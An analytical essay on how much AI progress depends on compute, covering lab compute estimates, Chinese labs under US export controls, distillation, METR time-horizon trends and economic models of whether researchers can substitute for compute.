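A company's total compute is a poor guide to how much it uses for research. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025, or around 900,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year. DeepMind may have used slightly more. Epoch AI infers this from an item in Alphabet's accounts that is mainly AI research and came to about $17 billion in 2025. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development, but DeepMind's cheaper chips would have given it more compute for each dollar. Nobody outside Alphabet knows how much of the $17 billion went on chips rather than salaries.

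Analysts disagree about which labs have the most compute. FutureSearch ranked xAI second of the five labs and Anthropic last, whereas Epoch AI has Anthropic third and xAI last. FutureSearch ranked Anthropic first for talent, which might help explain why its models have done better than one would expect from its compute. But people tend to judge a lab's talent partly by its models, so the talent ranking is not independent evidence.

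Successful models also help labs get more compute. Anthropic's stock of compute grew faster than any other lab's in 2025, nearly sixfold, largely because customers and investors liked its models. Some of the correlation between compute and capability must therefore exist because good models bring in money for chips. Google and Meta are better tests of how compute affects capability, because they could buy chips with advertising revenue whether or not their models were good. Their results have also differed more than any other lab's from what their compute would predict.

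Ideas also spread between labs, which makes it easier to follow than to lead. Epoch AI considers how a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. The lab could look for better methods, but testing them takes compute, and richer labs can usually pay more for the best researchers. It could also copy what the leaders discover. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and merely knowing that something works encourages others to try it. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. Large labs can copy small ones too. But copying takes time, and a lab that learned a rival's method on the day of release might need three months to train its own model.

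A follower can get more help from distillation, which means training on answers from the leaders' models. Epoch AI estimates from patchy evidence that this could reduce the compute needed several-fold. Distillation works less well for very small models, and a distilled model may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. Followers also have to do much of the reinforcement learning themselves. Epoch AI concludes that these methods narrow a tenfold gap in compute but probably do not close it.

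The gaps between the American labs are much smaller than that. OpenAI had less than three times as much compute as xAI at the end of 2025. If copying can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, it could make up for the whole difference. Comparing these five labs is therefore a weak test of how much compute matters, since good management or a borrowed idea can easily outweigh a twofold or threefold difference.

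Because ideas spread, comparisons between labs also understate what compute contributes. If OpenAI runs thousands of experiments and xAI copies the results, both labs benefit from OpenAI's chips. The gap between them then reflects only what xAI lost by having fewer chips of its own. Cutting compute at every lab could slow them all by more than that gap suggests, because there would be fewer discoveries to copy.

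### Whether compute is necessary or sufficient

Ample compute is clearly not enough to produce a leading model. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Meta had slightly more compute than xAI at the start of 2025 and about 60 per cent more at the end, yet Meta finished the year with a much worse model. Google's researchers had priority access to the world's largest stock of chips, but Google trailed labs with less compute through the summer of 2026.

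Whether a lab needs a lot of compute depends on its goal, but leading the field appears to require it. The models that have set records on the ECI since September 2024 came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three labs with the most compute at the end of 2025. xAI came close to joining them only after it built Colossus. Five labs are too few to show how much compute is enough.

Following the frontier closely takes much less compute than leading it. In 2026, the best models that anyone can download have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI, and many of these downloadable models come from Chinese labs with a small fraction of the American labs' compute.

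## Chinese labs under chip export controls

US export controls are the nearest thing to an experiment on a shortage of compute. Since October 2022 they have restricted Chinese labs' access to the best AI chips, however good the labs' models are and however much they would pay. Successful American labs can raise money for more chips, so it is hard to tell whether compute is a cause or a result of their success. Because the controls limit how many advanced chips a lab can get instead of only raising the price, they are evidence about how scarcity affects progress, but not about how much less compute labs would buy at a higher price.

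The first rules stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China without a licence and restricted exports of chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with the H800, whose slower connections to other chips kept it within the limits. The Commerce Department restricted the H800 too in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less processing power. The department added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again that summer, and in December said it would license the more powerful H200. In November 2026 the department's export office issued a rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, to stop them from getting around the controls "through remote computing arrangements" (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026),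 data centres using advanced chips now need a licence to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies there.

The export controls are a seriously flawed experiment on whether a compute shortage limits progress, because Chinese labs could stock up on H800s for a year, rent better chips abroad for four years, and buy smuggled ones throughout. Some of the shortage is also China's own choice, since Beijing has tried to do without American chips to build up its own industry, as Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* explains.

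### What Chinese lab leaders say

In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese business publication that money had never been his company's problem. "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem," he said, as translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Liang's hedge fund was paying for DeepSeek and he was not looking for investors, so he had less reason than most executives to exaggerate a shortage. He also estimated that China's best labs needed four times as much compute as the world's leaders to get the same result. He attributed half of that disadvantage to model design and training methods, and half to less efficient use of data. But when asked about innovation in China more generally, he blamed a lack of confidence and of knowledge about how to organise talented people.

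By 2026 DeepSeek also needed money, and it raised about $7.4 billion in its first outside funding after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the company, according to The Information. Minutes of a meeting with investors then leaked. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that the minutes quote Liang as attributing "all the differences" in talent, models and applications to computing power. According to the minutes, DeepSeek's compute amounted to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months.

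DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes. However, Fan and Li (2026) write in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the company paused its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. This suggests that the minutes are at least roughly genuine. This time Liang was talking to investors whose money would buy chips, so he had more reason to stress the shortage.

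His reported claim that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model the size of the largest American ones, even if it spent all its new funding on compute, looks doubtful. He said those models used about 800 billion parameters for each token. Training such a model on 35 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If H100s ran at 30 per cent of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour, the final run would cost roughly $300 million. Experiments might cost several times more, but the total would still be well below the $7.4 billion in new funding. But the final run would occupy all of DeepSeek's 20,000 chips for about 11 months. The number of chips therefore seems a tighter limit than the budget, unless DeepSeek has to pay far more than the usual rent.

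Liang also describes a limit other than compute in a transcript that appears to come from the same meeting, published by The Low Down, a newsletter about Asian business. He says that DeepSeek needs time to produce high-quality training data, and that more money or chips would not speed this up. American labs had started earlier. He says that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on data, and that exploratory research on how models could keep learning needed ideas and very few chips.

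Tencent also told analysts in November 2025 that it would invest less that year than planned because it could not get enough AI chips. This is strong evidence that its investment was limited by chip supply rather than by its budget. But its president had said in May that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models, so the shortage may have affected its cloud customers more than its researchers.

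In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years was at most 20 per cent. He said American labs could devote a great deal of compute to next-generation models, while Qwen used most of its compute to serve customers. At the same event Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), warned that the gap with the United States might be widening. This was unusually frank, since Z.ai had listed its shares only days earlier.

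DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model, published in December 2025, attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to the smaller amount of compute used in training. This is more informative than a general complaint about chips because the developers could compare their model with others on particular tests.

### R2's delay and the long wait for V4

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1, came out in January 2025. In August the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train the successor, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. The training kept running into technical problems, and DeepSeek could not complete a successful run even with help from Huawei engineers, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend chips for inference. The newspaper's sources said these problems were the main reason R2 missed its planned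 May release, and that preparing the data had also taken longer than expected.

If this account is right, the trouble came more from the quality of the chips and their software than from the number of chips. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. The export controls and pressure from Beijing both contributed to the delay. Without the controls, DeepSeek could have bought any Nvidia chip it liked and would have had little reason to try Ascend chips.

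DeepSeek continued its V series instead, releasing V3.1 in August 2025, V3.2 in December, and a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. The long gap of 16 months between V3 and V4 is poor evidence of a compute shortage on its own, because OpenAI had far more compute and took almost two years to get from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much of V4's training took place on Huawei chips. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used them for some of it, but Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, points out that "training" could mean pre-training or the less demanding post-training that follows. According to the leaked transcript, DeepSeek has about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that one Nvidia GB300 can do the work of three to five Huawei Ascend chips in inference and eight to ten in frontier training. DeepSeek's 16,000 would therefore be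 equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s for pre-training. They could plausibly have served DeepSeek's customers and done much of its post-training.

On 31 July DeepSeek released an improved version of V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model. Its size and design were unchanged, and all the gains came from more post-training, yet it beat the preview of the larger V4-Pro on several coding and agent tests. Much of post-training consists of having the model generate and check answers, which resembles inference and suits Huawei's chips relatively well. A lab short of the best chips can therefore still make progress by concentrating on work that weaker chips do adequately.

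Large pre-training runs on Chinese chips are also possible. Meituan, a delivery company, said it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham finds this technically plausible and estimates that the final run took around 33 days and used about 10²⁵ FLOP, half of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. LongCat performs well below the best models. Cunningham estimates that a run the size of the one for Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model from Moonshot AI, would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newer chips and five days on 50,000 Nvidia GB300s. A lab can wait seven weeks for one final run, but waiting ten times as long for the results of every large experiment would set it back far more.

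### How large the compute gap is

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site was running the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate combines the site's power capacity, based on the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, with estimates of Huawei's sales, used to infer which chips the site probably held. The total is about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

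This comparison reflects how much compute each country can gather in one place more than how much it has overall. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye. They count each chip as 0.76 H100-equivalents, so together the chips had about 40 per cent of the processing power that OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

Huawei cannot easily make more AI chips because it lacks memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, though the ratio should fall to 11 by 2028. In September, Huawei postponed the global launch of its AI chips because it could not meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

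Estimates of the national gap are smaller than Horinger suggests. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. Rhodium Group estimates that it will be six or seven to one in 2027 unless the United States enforces its controls more strictly. Its figure for China covers all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

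Gaps between individual labs vary much more. Parrack puts a leading American lab's compute at about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. But Denain and Wu found from MiniMax's and Z.ai's listing documents that MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025 and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai.

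Export controls are only one cause of the shortage of compute at Chinese labs. MiniMax and Z.ai are small companies and would have spent far less than OpenAI even with unrestricted access to chips. Private investors put $258.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures quoted by Futurism. Brookings, an American research institute, blames the shortage on both export controls and limited capital. It notes that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

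The controls clearly matter for the largest companies. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that importing three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Restricting imports on that scale affects China's total computing power far more than any likely change in Huawei's output would.

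### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the capability gap mostly fall between three and nine months. At the low end, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecast that China would be three to six months behind even though the United States had five times the compute. At the high end, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The table also includes the four-month lag of the best downloadable models, from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

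| Date | Source | Lag | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Amodei | 7–10 months | DeepSeek-V3 compared with earlier American models |
| January 2026 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 | Best Chinese and American models on the ECI |
| June 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months | Best downloadable and closed models on the ECI |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek's leaked minutes | 12–18 months | DeepSeek's view of its own position |
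| November 2026 | Ahmed | Up to 9 months | Where Chinese models may end up |

Some of the variation comes from the method. In June the best downloadable models were eight points behind the best closed models on the ECI. At the usual 14 points a year, that is seven months of progress, but Epoch AI estimated the lag at four months. Closed models had probably improved faster than usual just before the measurement, so the same gap in points would equal fewer months.

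The size of the American lead also depends on the test. Stanford found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent on the Arena leaderboard, where the top models score around 1,500. At that gap of about 40 points, the American model would win roughly 56 per cent of votes between the two. Many everyday questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, but Brookings finds a clear American lead on harder work, including mathematics, coding and long tasks for agents.

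Public comparisons also miss unreleased models. If American labs hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese labs do, the true lag is greater than these comparisons show. This might be one reason Liang put DeepSeek further behind than outsiders do, though he was also asking investors to help close the gap.

### Why a ninefold gap might produce a short lag

Chinese labs are doing somewhat better than their compute would suggest, judging by the gap between leading labs. The United States has nine times as much compute as China but leads by only four to nine months. This short lead is less evidence that compute is unimportant than it seems, because labs' compute grows so quickly. At OpenAI's 2025 growth rate, a ninefold gap takes about a year and a half to close, and the 3.5-fold gap between leading labs takes about ten months. The gap between labs is more relevant because no lab can use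 all of a country's chips.

The progress of the smaller Chinese labs is harder to explain. OpenAI spends 23 times as much on research as Z.ai, so by this simple conversion Z.ai should be about two years behind. The gap is smaller than that, so either compute matters much less than the conversion implies, or Z.ai benefits from compute that does not appear in its accounts.

Distillation provides one such benefit. Anthropic reported that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, according to Denain and Wu. If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 26 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text Meituan used to train LongCat. That is far too little to replace pre-training but could be very useful in post-training, where good examples are expensive to produce.

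Anthropic has an interest in stressing distillation because it sells Claude in competition with Chinese labs. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company told American policymakers that Chinese rivals were using distillation to close the gap quickly, and that it argued for tighter export controls. Still, Anthropic's figure for MiniMax is specific, and a lab that could buy as much compute as it liked would have less need to distill other labs' models.

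Smuggling also hides compute. The research firm SemiAnalysis says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is almost nine times the power Epoch AI estimates for Horinger. Even if the smuggled chips were no more efficient than Huawei's, they would provide the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, as much compute as all the 910Cs sold by March 2026. Estimates for individual labs are just as uncertain. The analyst Dylan Patel guessed in 2024 that DeepSeek had access to at least 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, while the company acknowledged only 10,000 older A100s.

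Chinese labs can also copy published ideas, as the trailing American labs do, so compute could have a large effect on progress at the frontier even though the lag is short.

The November 2026 rule may help show how much rented and smuggled chips have mattered. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against both, combined with an end to H200 licences, would widen the national compute gap in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. By the same conversion as before, this should eventually add five or six months to Chinese labs' lag. If the lag barely changes, the case that compute matters little will be much stronger.

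Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule appeared, according to SemiAnalysis. But the firm expects Chinese labs to adapt by training models at home and running them abroad. American companies are also trying to stop distillation, so even if the lag grows, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

For now, the hidden benefits seem large enough to explain why small Chinese labs keep up so well. Compute therefore probably matters more than the short lag suggests, but we can't tell from this how much more. Chinese labs also have less capital and started later on high-quality data, so even a much longer lag would not be entirely due to chips.

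### Whether scarcity produced better methods

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because it divides much of its network into "experts" and sends each token to a few of them. This cuts the arithmetic per token by about 94 per cent compared with using every parameter. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the memory each number takes and lets the chips calculate about twice as fast.

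A third method, multi-head latent attention, saves memory when the model is running. A language model normally stores a set of numbers for every earlier token in a conversation to refer back to. DeepSeek's method compresses these numbers and needs only 5 to 13 per cent as much memory, according to ChinaTalk. Each chip can therefore serve more users. DeepSeek priced V2, the first model to use the method, at about a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo and said it still made a small profit.

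Export controls clearly prompted some of DeepSeek's engineering. Nvidia had slowed the connections between H800 chips to comply with the 2022 rules, and sending tokens to experts on different chips depends heavily on those connections. DeepSeek wrote software that reserved part of each chip for communication, and it limited how many machines each token could be sent to. These changes mostly recovered performance lost to the controls, so they would be less useful to a lab with unrestricted chips.

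The case is weaker for the compression method. It began with a young researcher's own interest in alternatives to standard attention, and a team then spent months making it work. Liang did say that DeepSeek studied new designs to get more from limited resources, and in the 2026 transcript he argued that American labs had not become as good at cutting costs because they did not have to. But OpenAI and Google also had strong reasons to make their models cheaper to run, and Google had published work on dividing models into experts years before the export controls.

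V3's final training run used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, yet V3 was at least as good on many tests. But Llama was a poor standard of efficiency because it used all its parameters for every token. Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly in line with the normal trend, with the cost of a given capability falling about fourfold a year. He supports export controls and had reason to play down DeepSeek's success, but even on his account a lab with restricted chips had kept pace with the industry's rate of improvement.

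According to DeepSeek's leaked minutes, the company gets results comparable to the American labs' with a twentieth of their computing power, 12 to 18 months later. At Amodei's rate, that delay alone would reduce the compute needed by a factor of four to eight. The remaining factor of about 2.5 to 5 would come from DeepSeek's own methods, distillation and anything else it did better. This is a rough calculation from an unconfirmed claim, but if it is roughly right, it would be a great improvement on 2024, when Liang thought Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the leaders.

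DeepSeek publishes its methods, so better methods cannot make up for its shortage of chips for long. Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, applied DeepSeek-V2's training set-up to his own models soon after V2 came out. An American lab that adopts the same methods can use them on many more chips.

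## Estimates of how much progress depends on compute

Statistical studies estimate the effect of compute from how progress and its inputs have grown over time, because labs differ in too many ways, and copy each other too freely, for comparisons between them to give a reliable figure. Many studies measure progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks time horizons mainly on software tasks. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year.

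### Why horizons might grow in proportion to compute

OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same steady rate as its models' horizons. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that one caused the other, and that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of horizons. (Growth rates here are logarithmic, so half of ninefold growth a year is threefold growth.) Their argument starts with two equations:

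Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first, Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling the training compute. In the second, E is the compute available for experiments. More of it makes A rise faster, while β reflects how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. The result follows in four steps:

1. Differentiating the first equation shows that the growth rate of Y equals γ × (growth of C + growth of A). Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by one per cent.
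2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can hold steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so the growth of A settles at λ/β times the growth of E.
3. If labs keep splitting research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total, g. The growth rate of Y is then γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.
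4. Horizons and compute have both grown at constant rates, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, the growth of horizons is proportional to g.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and, in an appendix, take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, ten times the compute would eventually make horizons nearly eight times as long. Larger training runs would multiply horizons by about 2.8, and better methods would multiply them by about another 2.7.

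The second equation leaves out researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only scarce input to better methods. They acknowledge that this rules out rapid progress by AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. In a version that includes human researchers, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50, because OpenAI's staff had been growing only 1.6-fold a year. It is unclear from these steady trends which version is right, because staff, data and compute all grew together and any of them could have led to the better methods.

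The rule describes steady growth, but the same equations can be used to estimate the effect of a freeze in compute. The paper estimates that algorithmic efficiency is rising 3.5-fold a year. If that were the initial rate, β were 1 and compute stopped growing, horizons would lengthen by about 45 per cent in the first year and 22 per cent in the second, compared with about 230 per cent a year before the freeze. So even a model with no role for researchers predicts that progress would slow over a few years rather than stop suddenly.

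Whitfill and colleagues checked their claim about γ on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family were trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose roughly linearly with compute over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95 per cent after adjusting for how far each model departed from the Chinchilla balance of model size and training text. But there were only 30 data points, most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the lines flattened somewhat at the top.

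OpenAI expected its compute to keep growing at about its previous rate until around 2028 and then to slow. With that slowdown, the proportional rule implies that models would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, they would reach it seven years late. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the compute growth they need comes after the slowdown begins. If the flattening in the experiment is real, γ declines as compute grows, and even a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

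### Whether faster compute growth explains the recent acceleration

Horizons have since grown much faster than either of those forecasts. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours. At that pace, horizons would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in the autumn of 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections begins.

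By the proportional rule, compute would also have had to start growing about tenfold a year, but it grew more slowly. In 2025, OpenAI's total compute grew about 4.5-fold and Anthropic's nearly sixfold, which would imply doubling times of roughly 5.5 and 4.8 months. OpenAI's research compute probably grew only about 2.7-fold, judging by its research spending and the falling price of computing performance. Tenfold growth in 2026 is also implausible, because the two labs' spending on compute has lately been growing three- to fourfold a year.

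Faster compute growth may therefore explain part of the change at Anthropic, but it explains little or none of it at OpenAI. The acceleration also began before AI systems were doing much research. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of capability sped up around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. It cautions that its measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works especially well.

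Reasoning models suggest how progress could speed up without faster growth in total compute. Post-training had used such a small part of the total that labs could expand it many times over while adding little to the total. The proportional rule does not account for this because it treats all training compute alike. The gain cannot last indefinitely, because once post-training takes up a large part of the total, it can grow only about as fast as the total does.

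AI's own contribution to research is the other likely cause. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment by METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speed-up, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

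Errors in METR's measurements probably did not create the trend. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

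So the proportional rule has not held over a period of a year or two. It could still hold over a longer period if the gains from reasoning models run out and AI researchers need more chips to make further progress.

### How easily researchers can replace compute

If a lab's chips stop multiplying but its research labour does not, the effect depends on how well one replaces the other. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of compute. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one sets a limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research using this production function:

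F = [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is research compute, L is labour, and a is the weight on compute. A lab minimising the cost of a given amount of research will use more compute per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The size of that response gives σ, which is 2 if compute per researcher rises by 2 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the relative wage.

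The data contain only 27 observations, each for one lab in one year. They cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and do not separate researchers from other staff. Some wages come from financial statements and the rest from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they set it at a third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024.

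The first version uses research compute itself as the input. Over the decade, chips became far cheaper relative to wages, and labs used far more compute per researcher. Treating that increase as a response to prices gives a σ of 2.58, so compute and labour look like good substitutes.

In the second version, the input is the number of experiments a lab can run at near the size of its largest models, which is research compute divided by training compute. These experiments became more expensive over the decade, both in absolute terms and relative to researchers, because training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. If σ were above 1, labs would have replaced experiments with researchers, but they did not. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace such experiments at all.

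The second result depends heavily on its assumption about research compute. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and the estimate is based on how headcounts varied with relative prices among observations with the same training compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that this version could be badly wrong for that reason. Later evidence on labs' spending makes the assumption look worse. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. Nobody knows how that share has changed since 2014.

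The first result has problems too. Labs scaled up partly because they learned that large models work better, so they would have used more compute per researcher even if prices had stayed the same. Restricting the data to 2020 onwards lowers the estimate to 1.49. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89, which would mean compute and labour are weak complements.

The table shows research effort, as a multiple of its original level, for different values of σ when labour grows and compute stays flat. Compute and labour have equal weight. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a baseline σ of 0.61, taken from an economic model by Epoch AI, and gives a plausible range of 0 to 0.83.

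| σ | Labour doubles | Labour grows tenfold | Labour is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | No limit |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 0.61 | 1.36 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If labour doubles, research effort rises by 47 per cent under the first estimate and not at all under the second. A σ of 0.61 gives 36 per cent, which is close to the first estimate even though it implies a hard ceiling on research effort as labour grows further. The effect of a small change in labour is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if AI multiplied labour tenfold. Under the second estimate, research effort also falls if the largest models keep growing while research compute stays flat. Each near-frontier experiment then needs more compute, so a lab whose training runs double in size can run only half as many experiments, and its research effort halves however many researchers it has.

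### Methods that pay off only at scale

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at any scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure their effects, and took estimates for other innovations from the literature. Together, the innovations accounted for less than a 100-fold gain.

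Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with scale. The most important was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM design widens as training compute increases. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the resulting estimates of algorithmic progress in pre-training as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. In logarithmic terms, by these estimates, progress at small scale has been less than half as fast as at the frontier.

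Tadepalli reads the work of Whitfill and colleagues as attributing 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to compute. But if some software improvements help only because training runs have grown, part of that 46 per cent would not have happened without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing unless compute also increases.

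Cunningham and colleagues also suggest why this might overstate the problem. Labs may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up and had reason to look for them. A lab that expected its compute to stay flat would look for methods that work well at its current scale, as university researchers already do. We can't tell from the past decade how many such methods exist. DeepSeek's success in saving compute suggests that at least some do, though several of the methods it used came from larger labs.

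### The dispute over bottlenecks

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, thinks recent events have ruled out the strictest view of compute bottlenecks. On that view, progress can go no faster than the slower-growing input, research labour or compute, allows. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he points out that progress roughly doubled in speed even though research labour accelerated and compute growth did not. If labour could not replace compute at all, the extra labour should have made almost no difference.

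If the earlier split of 46 per cent for software also applies to Anthropic's progress, software would have to advance about 3.2 times as fast for overall progress to double while compute contributes as before. In the table, labour cannot speed up software at all if σ is 0, and can make it advance at most 3.0 times as fast if σ is 0.61. But at the bottom of METR's range, where overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, software would need to advance just 1.7 times as fast, which is well within the limit for a σ of 0.61. Davidson also acknowledges that some of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning making progress easier. The evidence therefore counts strongly against a σ near zero but cannot distinguish moderate complements from substitutes.

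Davidson still thinks compute could plausibly become a bottleneck later, and that this was always the best version of the bottleneck view. He also acknowledges that new methods may depend on larger training runs, as Gundlach's results suggest.

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland defended the importance of labour with a thought experiment about "slow corporations". They imagined a lab with as much compute for its experiments as a normal one but with fewer, weaker and much slower researchers. Most people expect such a lab to make much less progress. They argued that anyone who agrees needs a reason why faster and better researchers would not speed up progress by a similar amount.

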